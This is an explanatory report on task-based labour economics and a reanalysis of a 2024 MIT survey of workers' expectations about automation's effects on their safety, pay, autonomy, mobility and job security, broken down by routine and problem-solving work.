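# How Routine Work and Problem-Solving Shape What Workers Expect from Automation

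## What the task-based account of labour demand predicts for routine workers

Automation is the use of machines or software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to do tasks that people did before. Some workers expect it to take over the dangerous or tedious parts of their jobs, while others expect lower pay, closer supervision or dismissal. Researchers can ask workers separate questions about how they expect automation to affect their safety, pay, autonomy (control over what they do at work and when), upward mobility (the chance to develop new skills and grow in a career) and job security.

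The disagreement may come from the work itself. A new robot means different things to an assembler who fits the same part hundreds of times a shift and an engineer who works out why the line keeps stopping. Labour economists have a well-developed account of why. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, where a task is a unit of work activity that produces output, and they model machines as competing with people for individual tasks rather than whole jobs. They built this account to explain wages and employment, not opinions, but it fairly obviously implies that people whose work is mostly routine have the most to fear from automation.

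### From skills to tasks

Until the early 2000s, most economists who studied technology and pay sorted workers by skill, usually measured by schooling. In their standard model, new technology makes either skilled or unskilled workers more productive at everything they do. Computers seemed to favour skilled workers, because the firms and industries that adopted them also hired more college graduates. Economists called this skill-biased technical change, but critics complained that the phrase "merely labels the correlation". In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) took up this complaint and asked what computers do that makes graduates more useful to employers.

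The standard model also fit the facts poorly. In *Tasks at work*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Labor Economics*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) point out that when technology raises the productivity of skilled workers in such a model, the real wages of low-skilled workers always rise too, even as inequality widens. In the United States, real hourly pay did grow by 1.5 to 2 per cent a year for every education group through the 1960s and 1970s. But from 1980 to 2016, graduates' pay kept growing while the pay of workers without a college degree stagnated and, for men with a high-school education or less, fell in some periods. Employment also shifted out of production and clerical occupations, partly into managerial, professional and technical jobs and partly into lower-paid services. A model that ranks workers only from low to high skill cannot easily explain why technology would replace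 clerks and machine operators but not cleaners.

Separating skills from tasks avoids the difficulty. A skill is a capability that a worker uses to perform tasks, and a machine might perform those tasks instead.

### What counts as routine

Autor and colleagues call a task routine if machines can accomplish it by following "explicit programmed rules". Examples include moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line and monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. They base this definition on how computers work. In their account, a computer carries out stored instructions that specify in advance what to do in every contingency, much as the Jacquard loom of 1801 wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards.

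A task is non-routine if nobody understands its rules well enough to program them. Autor and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Most adults can drive through city traffic or read the handwriting on a personal cheque, but in 2003 nobody could explain how they did it in enough detail for a computer to follow.

The definition does not consider boredom, schooling, prestige or whether the work feels the same every day. A lorry driver who covers one stretch of motorway all year does non-routine work by this standard, while a trained bookkeeper does a good deal of routine work. What counts as routine also changes with technology. Driving in traffic and reading a handwritten cheque are now poor examples of non-routine work, since software drives taxis and reads handwriting. Autor and colleagues allowed for such changes by writing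 that flexible problem-solving does not "(yet)" lend itself to computerisation.

They then crossed this distinction with another, between cognitive tasks, which process information, and manual ones. That gives four cells, each with its own prediction about computers. One occupation stands for each cell here:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Bank teller: computers replace much of the labour | Doctor making a diagnosis: computers strongly complement the labour |
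| **Manual** | Repetitive assembly worker: computers replace much of the labour | Lorry driver: little scope for either |

Technology complements labour, in this sense, when it makes the worker's own contribution more valuable. A lawyer who can search case law quickly writes a better brief, and a manager with up-to-date market figures makes better decisions. The occupations in the grid stand for tasks, and no real job falls wholly within one cell. Cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions, but they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation, so part of the job remained.

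To test the scheme, Autor and colleagues followed the American workforce from 1960 to 1998 using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which US Department of Labor examiners had rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations. Industries that relied more on routine work in 1960, before computers arrived, later adopted more computers. A routine share of tasks ten points higher in 1960 was associated with a share of workers using a computer about 13 points higher in 1997. Between 1970 and 1998 the average worker's job fell 8.7 points in the 1960 percentile ranking of routine cognitive work and rose 11.5 points in the ranking of managerial and interpersonal work. These results go in the direction the grid predicts, but the 1960 routine share accounts for only a tenth of the variation in computer use across industries. The proxies are also rough, since finger dexterity stands in for routine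 manual work but non-routine jobs such as dentistry require a lot of it too.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The grid shows which tasks machines take, but not what happens to the people who did them, because a cheaper way of doing one task changes the demand for all the others. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) offers a framework for working this out, and Acemoglu and colleagues give a fuller version. Producing anything requires many tasks, and each goes to whichever can do it most cheaply, a group of workers at their going wage or a machine. Automation happens when a machine becomes the cheapest way of doing something that people used to do.

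When a machine takes over some of workers' tasks, demand for those workers falls. This is the displacement effect. But the product also becomes cheaper to make, so the economy produces more, and demand rises for every task that still needs people, including tasks in jobs in which nothing was automated. This is the productivity effect. Technology can also create new work. Radiology became an occupation because of advances in radiography, and delivery platforms depend on smartphones and satellite positioning. Acemoglu and colleagues call the resulting gain in demand reinstatement, the reverse of displacement.

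In the simplest version of their model, where each group of workers keeps to its own tasks, they write one wage equation for automation and one for new tasks. Added together, the two give

$$d\ln w_g = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(d\ln y \;-\; d\ln\Gamma_g^{\text{auto}} \;+\; d\ln\Gamma_g^{\text{new}} \;-\; d\ln M\right)$$

For small changes, $d\ln$ before a quantity means its percentage change. On the left is the real wage of worker group $g$. On the right, $y$ is total output, and its growth is the productivity effect. $d\ln\Gamma_g^{\text{auto}}$ is the proportion of the group's tasks, weighted by value, that machines take over. $d\ln\Gamma_g^{\text{new}}$ is the proportion that new tasks add, and $d\ln M$ corrects for output being spread over more tasks. $\lambda$ measures how readily producers swap one task for another when prices change. In the model, $\lambda$ is between zero and one, so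 producers swap tasks reluctantly and the factor $1/\lambda$ magnifies everything inside the brackets. The whole adjustment is in wages because the number of workers is held fixed. If people can work less or leave, hours move in the same direction as pay.

The output term has no subscript $g$, so every group gets the same wage gain from growth, and groups differ only in the tasks they lose and the new ones they pick up. A group that loses no tasks gains when other people's work is automated. A group that loses tasks comes out behind unless growth and new tasks together outweigh the loss, which depends heavily on how much cheaper the machine is than the people it replaces. If it is far cheaper, output grows a lot. If it is barely cheaper, firms will still buy it, but output grows little and the displaced group's real wage falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. Given competitive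 markets, constant returns to scale and a plentiful supply of capital, the model does imply that automation raises the *average* wage, but a group whose own task term is large and negative can still lose.

The same software can raise demand for one job and reduce it for another, as an example with invented numbers shows. An insurer settles 1,200 claims a week. For each claim, a clerk spends 30 minutes typing details into forms and 10 minutes on the phone to the customer, and an investigator spends 20 minutes deciding whether the customer's account is believable. This takes 800 hours of clerks' time and 400 hours of investigators' time a week. The insurer then buys software that does the typing. Because claims now cost less to settle, it cuts its premiums, and business grows by a quarter, to 1,500 claims a week. Investigators still spend 20 minutes on each claim, so demand for them rises to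 500 hours. Clerks now only make the phone calls, so demand for them falls to 250 hours.

Growth raised hours in both jobs by 25 per cent, but the clerks had already lost three-quarters of their tasks. The number of claims would have had to quadruple to keep them at 800 hours. Suppose the software also creates a new task, checking its entries, which takes five minutes per claim. If the clerks get this task, they recover 125 hours but still have less than half the hours they began with. If the investigators get it, their hours rise to 625 and the clerks recover none.

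Who gets the new tasks has mattered a great deal in practice. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that between 1980 and 2016 automation took over 19 per cent of American workers' tasks on average, while new tasks added 22 per cent. Workers without a college degree lost between 20 and 30 per cent and graduates lost little, yet the new tasks went disproportionately to the more educated. Across 500 groups defined by education, age, gender, ethnicity and birthplace, they find that a 10 per cent loss of tasks is associated with 12 per cent lower wages and 8.2 per cent fewer hours worked per person, relative to other groups. These comparisons don't measure how much of the loss general growth offset.

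The insurer example also leaves out workers outside the company. Clerks who lose their hours compete for other work close to what they already know, which puts pressure on the pay of receptionists or sales assistants whose own tasks were never automated. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects. Because of them, the routine workers whom automation hurts first do not bear all of the losses.

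### From labour demand to workers' expectations

None of this theory mentions what workers think. Krzywdzinski (2022), in *Toward a Socioeconomic Company-Level Theory of Automation at Work*, sums up its forecast for people in routine jobs as either lost employment or stagnating and falling wages. To get from there to a forecast about opinion takes three premises:

1. Routine tasks are the ones that machines take over, so a more routine job has a higher exposure, meaning that a larger share of its tasks are ones a technology could do or is already doing.
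2. Workers can tell how exposed their own tasks are.
3. Workers who see that their tasks are exposed expect worse outcomes from automation.

If all these assumptions hold, people in routine jobs should be more pessimistic about automation than people who mostly solve problems with no set procedure.

The premise about routine tasks has the most research behind it, but Krzywdzinski disputes it. He argues that economists seldom define "routine" clearly and tend to mean repetitive unskilled work, although research on such jobs finds a good deal of improvisation and problem-solving. His main example is car assembly, which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne gave a 98 per cent probability of automation in 2013. Yet the number of car assembly workers in Germany rose from 113,100 in 1999 to 169,800 in 2018, and the number per thousand cars produced rose from 20 to 33. Although the individual steps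 may well be routine, a modern car has several thousand parts, some rigid and some soft, in a growing number of variants, and the process goes wrong often enough to need people who can fix it. The example is a weaker refutation than it looks, because Frey and Osborne's estimate had no date attached and only five years had passed. It does show that employment can rise for a long time in a job that scores as highly routine.

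The American estimates have a gap at the same point. To measure how many tasks each group lost, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that automation displaces only workers in routine occupations, which they define as the third of occupations with the most routine content. Their results fit this assumption well but don't independently prove it. It is also unclear whether an assumption made for robots and rule-following software applies to generative AI, which can draft a legal argument without anyone having written down the rules.

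Economists rarely need the premise about workers' self-knowledge, because in their models a clerk's wage falls whether or not the clerk saw it coming. A forecast of workers' opinions does need it, and Polanyi's remark gives some reason to doubt it. People who cannot say how they do a task may be poor judges of whether someone could program it. Survey respondents who call their work routine are also using the everyday meaning of the word, not the economists' definition. A lorry driver who takes the same motorway all year can reasonably call the job routine, although the task-based account classes driving as non-routine.

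Even workers who judge their exposure correctly need not be pessimistic. The equation has positive terms as well as a negative one, and a clerk at the insurer who expects to move to checking the software's entries may look forward to the change. The theory also predicts outcomes for groups, while workers answer about their own prospects, and many may expect to be among those who keep their hours.

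The task-based account predicts wages and employment, which correspond closely to pay and job security. It addresses upward mobility only indirectly, through new tasks and who gets them, and it does not include safety or autonomy. A robot that takes over heavy lifting in a warehouse can reduce demand for warehouse workers and also reduce back strain for those who remain, so a worker who expects both is not contradicting the model.

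## How surveys measure routine work, problem-solving and expectations

To test whether routine workers are more pessimistic about automation, researchers need to measure who does routine work and what those workers expect, and both are hard to measure. Researchers can use a reference database to give everyone in an occupation the same score, or they can ask workers what they do on the job. The two methods often give different results, more so for routine work than for physical or analytical work.

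### Scores for whole occupations

Most task-based research uses occupational scores. In the United States, these scores first came from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and now come from its successor, the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), a Department of Labor database. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor built a widely used routine score from six O\*NET ratings. Three concern cognitive work: how important it is to repeat the same tasks, how important it is to be exact, and how structured the work is. The other three concern manual work: controlling machines and processes, keeping a pace set by equipment, and time spent making repetitive motions.

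These scores cover every occupation in fine detail and don't depend on the opinions of the workers whose attitudes a researcher wants to explain. But they only loosely match the economists' idea of routine. Surgery, for instance, requires great exactness but doesn't follow a fixed script. The Department of Labor also updates the ratings infrequently, so a score may describe an occupation as it was before the latest software arrived.

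The biggest weakness of occupation-level scores is that everyone with the same job title gets the same score. Nikolova, Lepinteur and Cnossen (2023) point out in *Just Another Cog in the Machine?* that two general managers can spend their days on very different activities. They cite the economist Alexandra Spitz-Oener, who found that about 85 per cent of the growth in analytical work in West Germany between 1979 and 1999 happened within occupations, where fixed scores would have missed it.

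Estimates of how many jobs are at high risk of automation can change greatly depending on whether researchers assume that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks. *Smart manufacturing and tasks automation in the steel industry* (Antonazzo, Stroud and Weinel, 2023) gives examples from two countries. In the United States, the estimate was 38 per cent under that assumption and 9 per cent when tasks could vary from job to job. In Germany, it fell from 47.2 to 15 per cent. The assumption pushes most jobs towards very high or very low risk, whereas letting tasks vary puts most of them in the middle.

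### Asking workers what they do

Autor and Handel (2013), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, compared the two methods by analysing survey data on 1,333 American workers in 241 occupations. Their scale of routine work combined four answers, one on how much of the day a worker spent on short, repetitive tasks and three on whether the worker had no face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers or trainees. Their scale of abstract work combined the length of the documents people read, their use of mathematics, the time they spent supervising others, and how often they solved problems that took at least 30 minutes.

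They then checked these answers against O\*NET. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two methods ranked workers identically, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. Among individual workers, the correlation was 0.33 for routine work, 0.47 for abstract work and 0.50 for physical work. Averaging the answers within each occupation raised the routine correlation to 0.48. The two methods partly agree, but a study that finds no relationship using one measure of routine work might find one using the other.

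Occupation, education and demographic characteristics together explained 49 per cent of the variation in the routine scale. The rest could be real differences between people with the same job title, or noise in their answers. Autor and Handel tested this with wages, since pure noise should not predict pay. Among people in the same occupation, a worker who scored one standard deviation higher on abstract work earned about 7 per cent more, and one who scored that much higher on physical work earned about 14 per cent less. For routine work the gap was only 3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Self-reports therefore capture real differences in problem-solving and physical work within occupations, but the evidence is weaker for routine work.

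Nikolova and colleagues tried to improve on this by covering more aspects of routine. They used face-to-face interviews with 16,862 workers in 20 European countries, held in 2010 and 2015. Their routine index has seven items, including monotonous tasks, repetitive hand or arm movements, a pace that depends on a machine, and tasks lasting less than one minute or less than ten minutes. A separate abstract index covers solving unforeseen problems alone, doing complex tasks and learning new things. A social index mostly covers dealing with customers and other outsiders, and a physical index covers heavy loads and tiring positions. Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the items in an index move together, is 0.66 for the routine index and 0.63 for the abstract one. Both indices are usable but less consistent than researchers usually want, which is an alpha of about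 0.7.

Two items in the routine index measure whether workers can change the order of their tasks and the speed of their work, which is close to measuring autonomy. If people with little control over their work count as routine workers, it is hard to tell whether routine work or lack of control shapes their view of automation.

### The MIT survey

*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked the same people about their tasks and what they expected from automation. The two earlier studies did not ask about expectations. All five researchers were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The polling company Ipsos surveyed workers in January 2024 in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Australia. The paper reports a sample of more than 9,000 workers, but its country counts add up to 8,868. Of these,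 4,833 were in the United States, and each of the other countries contributed between 500 and 511.

Amazon sponsored the survey. The researchers state that they designed it and carried out the research independently, with further funding from the Siegel Family Endowment and support from a joint MIT–Amazon research programme. Amazon has an interest in how warehouse workers feel about robots, which is a reason to check how the researchers drew their categories. Readers can do some of this using the published number of workers in each category.

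The questionnaire had more than 200 questions. Near the start, workers reported how often they collaborated with others, performed routine tasks, worked with their hands, solved complex problems and came up with new ideas. Questions about the effects of automation came later, so people's feelings about robots were less likely to influence how they described their jobs. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that workers may have had different ideas of what counts as routine.

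The glossary in the paper's appendix defines routine workers as those who perform routine tasks "most" or "all" of the time, and applies the same rule to complex problem-solving. The main text instead describes a five-point scale on which "agree" or "strongly agree" counts as frequent. Both definitions probably describe the same variable, because both sets of figures put just under half of workers in the routine group and a little over a quarter in the problem-solving group. The glossary's definition also better fits a question about frequency.

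One appendix table, which breaks Americans down by race and education, fits neither description. Its routine shares average about 64 per cent, compared with 49 per cent in the main text. The main text also gives 64 per cent as the share of Americans satisfied with their jobs, so the column may have the wrong heading.

### Five outcomes and a net score

Workers rated the impact of automation and new technologies on their own jobs from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), with 3 as neutral. The paper reports five outcomes. Its descriptions of the questionnaire also mention productivity, so there were probably six questions. For each outcome, the net score is the share of workers who answered 4 or 5 minus the share who answered 1 or 2, in percentage points. The executive summary by Armstrong and colleagues gives the shares for the whole sample:

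| Outcome | What workers judged | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | How safe and comfortable the work is | 44.9% | 42.6% | 12.5% | 32.4 |
| Pay | How much they earn | 28.8% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 3.9 |
| Autonomy | Control over what they do and when | 37.9% | 42.2% | 19.9% | 18.0 |
| Upward mobility | Developing skills and growing in a career | 49.5% | 35.0% | 15.5% | 33.9 |
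| Job security | How secure the job is | 30.5% | 42.5% | 27.0% | 3.5 |

A net score near zero can reflect divided opinion as well as indifference. More than half of the workers expected automation to change their job security, and they split almost evenly over whether the change would be good. The score also gives a mild worry the same weight as a severe one.

Differences between small groups need care as well. If $p$ is the positive share, $q$ the negative share and $n$ the number of workers, the standard error of the net score in a simple random sample is

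$$\sqrt{\frac{p+q-(p-q)^2}{n}}$$

For the job security answers in the table, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3 points either way for the largest job-type group in the paper (2,066 workers) and about 11 points for the smallest (168 workers).

The overall scores also lean heavily towards American opinion. Weighting each country's job security score by its number of respondents reproduces the overall score of 3.5, which means that every respondent counted equally, and 54 per cent of them were American. Americans were also the most pessimistic about job security, at −4.6. If every country counted equally, the overall score would be 11.4, with much of the increase coming from Poland, which scored 48.6. Neither average is the correct one, but the 3.5 reflects the views of Americans more than those of workers in the other eight countries combined.

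"Impact" is also a broad word. It covers changes workers have already felt and ones they only foresee, and "automation and new technologies" could mean a robot arm or a chatbot. Other surveys use narrower questions. For *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025), Pew Research Center asked 5,273 employed Americans about AI alone in October 2024. About a third expected it to mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. That share is close to the 27 per cent in the MIT survey who expected harm to their job security, but a person could feel safe in their present job and still expect fewer openings elsewhere.

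People also answer differently about themselves and about the economy. About half of the workers in the MIT survey picked increased layoffs from a list of automation's possible effects on the wider economy. When Armstrong and colleagues showed workers pictures of particular machines, 57 to 58 per cent of those who saw the humanoid robots agreed that the machine would displace jobs. Ipsos' *Americans are hopeful automation and robotics technology will have a positive impact* (2023), a separate poll of 1,024 American adults, previewed the company's work with MIT and Amazon. Its respondents expected automation to hurt the US job market, but about half or more expected it to benefit the economy and people in their own community. The net scores are about a worker's own job, so they do not measure support for automation in general.

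### How much the two kinds of work overlap

Studies based on occupational scores usually sort workers into routine and non-routine. Acemoglu and colleagues did this when they treated the most routine third of occupations as the ones open to automation. In the MIT survey a worker can be both a routine worker and a frequent problem-solver, and the paper's counts show how often this happens:

| Group | Frequent problem-solving | Less frequent | All | Share who often solve problems |
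|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, routine | 678 | 1,692 | 2,370 | 29% |
| Office, other | 855 | 2,066 | 2,921 | 29% |
| Physical, routine | 242 | 736 | 978 | 25% |
| Physical, other | 168 | 562 | 730 | 23% |
| All routine | 920 | 2,428 | 3,348 | 27% |
| All other | 1,023 | 2,628 | 3,651 | 28% |

Routine workers in the MIT sample were therefore about as likely as other workers to solve complex problems, which leaves enough people in every combination to compare. This is surprising because in Autor and Handel's survey, workers who spent more time on repetitive tasks tended to solve long problems less often, with a correlation of −0.25. If the MIT sample had followed the same pattern, roughly 21 per cent of routine workers and 34 per cent of the others would have reported frequent problem-solving.

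The difference probably comes from the questions. Autor and Handel asked about fairly concrete things: short, repetitive tasks and problems that take at least half an hour. Armstrong and colleagues largely let respondents decide what "routine" and "complex" meant. In their data, 920 people, or 13 per cent of those in the table, reported doing both kinds of work most or all of the time. Nobody can spend most of the day on each of two separate activities. Some of them may have meant that the two happen together, as when a technician solves problems during a standard inspection. Others were probably describing what their job feels like rather than adding up hours.

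Some people may choose high answers whatever the question. They would report a lot of routine work and a lot of problem-solving, and would probably also rate automation highly. Workers who report both would then look optimistic about automation even if their jobs had no effect on their expectations.

The table covers only 6,999 of the 8,868 workers. Missing answers cannot be the main reason, because the paper's regressions use the same three variables for the full sample. The country figures imply about 1,700 physical workers in total, and the table has 1,708, so nearly all of the 1,869 missing workers must count as office workers under the glossary's definition. The table may leave out some occupations that fit neither label well, but Armstrong and colleagues do not explain the gap. The shares of routine workers and problem-solvers are almost the same in the full sample as in the table,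 so the omission probably did not cause the lack of correlation.

### Three jobs that are hard to classify

A warehouse picker who also clears conveyor jams would have a high occupational score for routine, since the job involves repetitive motions at a pace set by equipment, and the picker would probably agree. Whether clearing jams counts as complex problem-solving is less clear. Antonazzo and colleagues describe fieldwork by the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer, who found that an assembly-line worker in charge of eight robots stepped in 20 to 30 times a shift, mostly to prevent failures. If each intervention took five minutes, they would fill about a quarter of an eight-hour shift, too little to count as "most" of the time. Few would meet Autor and Handel's 30-minute threshold either, but they would count under Nikolova and colleagues' question about solving unforeseen problems. Antonazzo and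 colleagues conclude from cases like this that tasks lie on a continuum, according to how much human intervention they need, and that dividing them into routine and non-routine hides it.

Bookkeeping scores as routine because it is repetitive, structured and exact. But if software now enters the invoices, a particular bookkeeper may spend most of the week working out why two sets of figures disagree. Asking the worker would reveal this change, which isn't apparent from the job title. Such problem-solving seems to be common in office work: 35 per cent of the clerical workers in Autor and Handel's survey faced a problem every day that took at least half an hour to solve. The bookkeeper might still call the work "routine" in the everyday sense of regular, though, because the accounts need reconciling at the end of every month.

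The MIT survey classifies jobs in operations, production and warehousing as physical, and its glossary counts all others as office jobs. Under this rule, a hairdresser is an office worker, and so is a nurse who spends the day lifting patients, unless nurses are among the people missing from the table. How such jobs are classified affects the comparison between office and physical workers.

Many of the "office" workers in the MIT survey must be on their feet. Only 20 per cent of the Americans in that survey are counted as having physical jobs, while 60 per cent of the workers in Autor and Handel's American survey spent at least half their time on physical tasks such as standing, handling objects or operating equipment. The surveys are more than a decade apart and define physical work differently, but that can hardly account for a gap of 40 points. The problem matters most for safety, because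 a nurse who hopes for a machine to help with lifting raises the office group's safety score. Armstrong and colleagues asked people how often they worked with their hands, and grouping workers by that answer would have separated nurses from accountants.

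## What office and physical workers expect for safety, pay, autonomy, mobility and job security

Armstrong and colleagues sorted the workers in the MIT survey into eight groups by whether their job is office or physical, whether it is often routine, and whether it often involves solving complex problems. Among workers who don't often solve complex problems, those with routine work expect worse pay and less job security than those without it, as the task-based account would predict if it extends to opinion. But among frequent problem-solvers, routine workers are more optimistic than the others, contrary to that prediction.

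These are the net scores for all eight groups, in percentage points. "Often" means most or all of the time.

| Job type | Routine work | Problem-solving | Workers | Safety | Pay | Autonomy | Upward mobility | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | less often | less often | 2,066 | 31.4 | 5.3 | 20.8 | 37.1 | 5.4 |
| Office | often | less often | 1,692 | 29.7 | −6.4 | 11.0 | 27.8 | −5.4 |
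| Office | less often | often | 855 | 38.9 | 13.6 | 28.4 | 47.5 | 8.8 |
| Office | often | often | 678 | 43.4 | 24.9 | 33.3 | 44.5 | 24.6 |
| Physical | less often | less often | 562 | 32.6 | 0.9 | 18.3 | 32.6 | 1.6 |
| Physical | often | less often | 736 | 32.1 | −6.8 | 6.7 | 16.8 | −5.6 |
| Physical | less often | often | 168 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 24.4 | 47.0 | 11.9 |
| Physical | often | often | 242 | 32.6 | 26.9 | 25.2 | 32.6 | 21.5 |

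Only four of the forty scores are negative, and none is below −7. All four are for pay or job security among routine workers who do not often solve complex problems. On job security, routine office workers in this group score −5.4, compared with 24.6 for those who often solve complex problems. If 42.5 per cent of each group gave a neutral answer, as in the whole sample, then about 26 per cent of the first group expected automation to help their job security and 31 per cent expected it to hurt. In the second group, about 41 per cent expected it to help and 16 per cent expected it to hurt.

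### How big a gap has to be

The groups differ greatly in size, so the same gap can be reliable in one row and meaningless in another. In a simple random sample, the margins of error for job security would be about 11 and 10 points for the two smallest groups, both of them physical problem-solvers. Pollsters also weight respondents to match the population, which increases the variance of an estimate by a factor called the design effect. This factor was 1.18 in the 2023 poll that Ipsos ran as a preview of the MIT study and 1.16 in Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,533 Americans who were working or wanted to work. A design effect of 1.18 would widen the two margins to about 12 and 10 points.

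The gap between two groups' scores has a wider margin of error than either score alone. With the same design effect, the gap between the two large groups of office workers who do not often solve problems must exceed about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For the two small groups of physical workers who often solve problems, it must exceed about 15 points. These thresholds assume that opinion within each group is as divided as in the whole sample. The table also has twenty gaps between routine and non-routine workers, so one would probably pass its threshold by chance even if routine work made no difference.

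### Pay and job security

Office workers who do not often solve problems score 5.3 on pay if their work is less routine and −6.4 if it is routine, a gap of −11.7 points. Among office workers who often solve problems, the same comparison goes from 13.6 to 24.9, a gap of +11.3. The relationship between routine work and expected pay depends on a third variable, which statisticians call an interaction. They measure its size by subtracting one gap from the other, which gives a difference of differences:

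$$(24.9 - 13.6) - (-6.4 - 5.3) = 11.3 - (-11.7) = 23.0$$

If routine work went with the same drop in optimism for everyone, the result would be zero. Doing the same for job security and for physical jobs gives the following, with approximate margins of error that include the design effect:

| | Routine gap, problem-solving less often | Routine gap, problem-solving often | Difference of differences | Margin of error |
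|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, office | −11.7 | +11.3 | 23.0 | ±9 |
| Pay, physical | −7.7 | +11.4 | 19.1 | ±18 |
| Job security, office | −10.8 | +15.8 | 26.6 | ±10 |
| Job security, physical | −7.2 | +9.6 | 16.8 | ±19 |

The evidence for a reversal is strong in office jobs, where each of the four gaps is larger than its margin of error and both differences are more than twice theirs. Physical jobs follow the same pattern, but the sample of 410 physical problem-solvers is too small to establish it separately. The difference for pay is just larger than its margin of error, and the one for job security is slightly smaller. The data also don't establish that the interaction is weaker in physical jobs, since the office and physical figures for job security are about 10 points apart, well within the sampling error of that comparison.

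Among routine office workers, those who often solve problems score 30.0 points higher on job security than those who do not. Among other office workers the advantage is 3.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two advantages is 26.6 points, the same as when the calculation is done in the other direction. Armstrong and colleagues call the amount of cognitive work the most reliable predictor of a positive attitude towards automation, but for job security in office jobs, that is true mainly of people whose work is also routine. For expected pay, problem-solving goes with an 8.3-point advantage even among office workers with less routine work, though this is still far below the 31.3 points among those with routine work.

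The interaction also explains why Armstrong and colleagues report "mixed results" for their hypothesis that routine workers would view automation less favourably, and why they describe the link as weak. Their regressions include routine work and problem-solving as separate variables, with no term for having both, so they estimate only one average effect of routine work. Here that average combines a sizeable negative gap with a sizeable positive one. When the groups in the table are pooled regardless of problem-solving, routine workers score 4.8 points lower than others on pay and 3.3 points lower on job security. These figures understate the differences that go with routine work, because the opposing gaps partly cancel out.

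The task-based account therefore predicts workers' opinions better than the paper's regressions suggest. Nearly three-quarters of the routine workers in the table do not often solve complex problems, and they are more pessimistic about pay and job security than comparable workers in less routine jobs. The prediction fails for routine workers who often solve complex problems, who are more optimistic about both outcomes than any other group in the survey. This may be because of the combination of tasks or because of the kind of person who reports having both.

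### Autonomy

Among workers who do not often solve problems, those with routine jobs again score lower on control over what they do and when, by 9.8 points in office jobs and 11.6 in physical ones. This gap disappears among problem-solvers. Routine office problem-solvers score 4.9 points higher than less routine ones, and in physical jobs the two groups score about the same, at 25.2 and 24.4. Both differences are within the margin of error.

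Routine physical workers without frequent problem-solving have the lowest autonomy score in the table, at 6.7, but more of them expect automation to increase their control than to reduce it. This group would include a warehouse picker who follows a scanner's instructions all day, for whom a new machine could easily mean another source of instructions.

### Upward mobility

Workers as a whole are most hopeful about upward mobility. In all four comparisons, workers with routine jobs score lower on it than workers with non-routine jobs. Among those who do not often solve problems, the gap is 9.3 points in office jobs and 15.8 points in physical jobs (32.6 versus 16.8). Among problem-solvers, it is a negligible 3.0 points in office jobs and 14.4 points in physical jobs (47.0 versus 32.6). The 14.4-point gap is slightly smaller than its margin of error, but it is close to the 15.8-point gap, which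 comes from much larger groups.

Workers who do a lot of problem-solving score 10 to 17 points higher on mobility than those who do little, in every comparison. The size of this gap differs between workers with high and low levels of routine work by only 6.3 points in office jobs and 1.4 in physical jobs, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Problem-solving and routine work therefore act more or less separately on mobility expectations, with problem-solving linked to more optimism and routine work to less. Physical workers who do a lot of both score 32.6, the same as those who do little of either.

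Routine problem-solvers are not the most hopeful group about mobility, which is some evidence against the idea that people who report both kinds of work simply give high answers to everything. Mobility is also the outcome about which routine workers are most consistently pessimistic. For example, a clerk whose insurer automates the typing has reason to ask whether checking the software's entries will lead to a better job.

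### Safety and comfort

Expectations about safety hardly vary with routine work, except among physical workers who often solve problems. Among workers who do not often solve problems, those with routine work score 1.7 points lower than those with less routine work in office jobs and 0.5 points lower in physical jobs. Among office workers who often solve problems, those with routine work score 4.5 points higher. Physical workers who often solve problems score 32.6 if their work is routine and 41.1 if it is less routine, but the groups are so small that this 8.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

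Workers who frequently solve problems have safety scores 7.5 to 13.7 points higher in three of the four comparisons. Routine physical workers are again the exception, scoring 32.6 with frequent problem-solving and 32.1 without it.

Most people, whatever their tasks, seem to see some benefit in using automation for safety. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports a survey of 26,415 people in the 27 European Union countries, conducted in April and May 2024. Two-thirds of respondents approved of using digital technologies, including AI, to improve workers' safety and security. By comparison, 49 per cent were positive about using them to allocate tasks or manage shifts, and 78 per cent were concerned about using them to dismiss workers automatically.

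Some press coverage misrepresented the MIT result. In *Automation Has a Positive Impact on Workplace Safety, Global Workers Say*, Yaniz wrote that the survey suggests automation "significantly improves workplace safety". The survey recorded what people expect for their own safety and comfort, and it contained no injury data.

Physical workers score 33.2 on average, against 33.6 for office workers, although physical workers might be expected to see more to gain because they do the lifting and stand next to the machines. Part of the reason may be that the survey classes nurses and hairdressers as office workers. The question also covers comfort as well as safety, so software that saves someone an afternoon of copying figures could count as an improvement.

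### How office and physical workers compare

Averaging the scores in the eight-group table in proportion to the size of each group gives one overall gap for each way of dividing the workforce:

| Outcome | Problem-solvers compared with others | Routine workers compared with others | Physical workers compared with office workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +8.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Pay | +20.2 | −4.8 | −2.7 |
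| Autonomy | +14.2 | −6.8 | −5.6 |
| Upward mobility | +14.0 | −10.2 | −9.5 |
| Job security | +16.4 | −3.3 | −2.6 |

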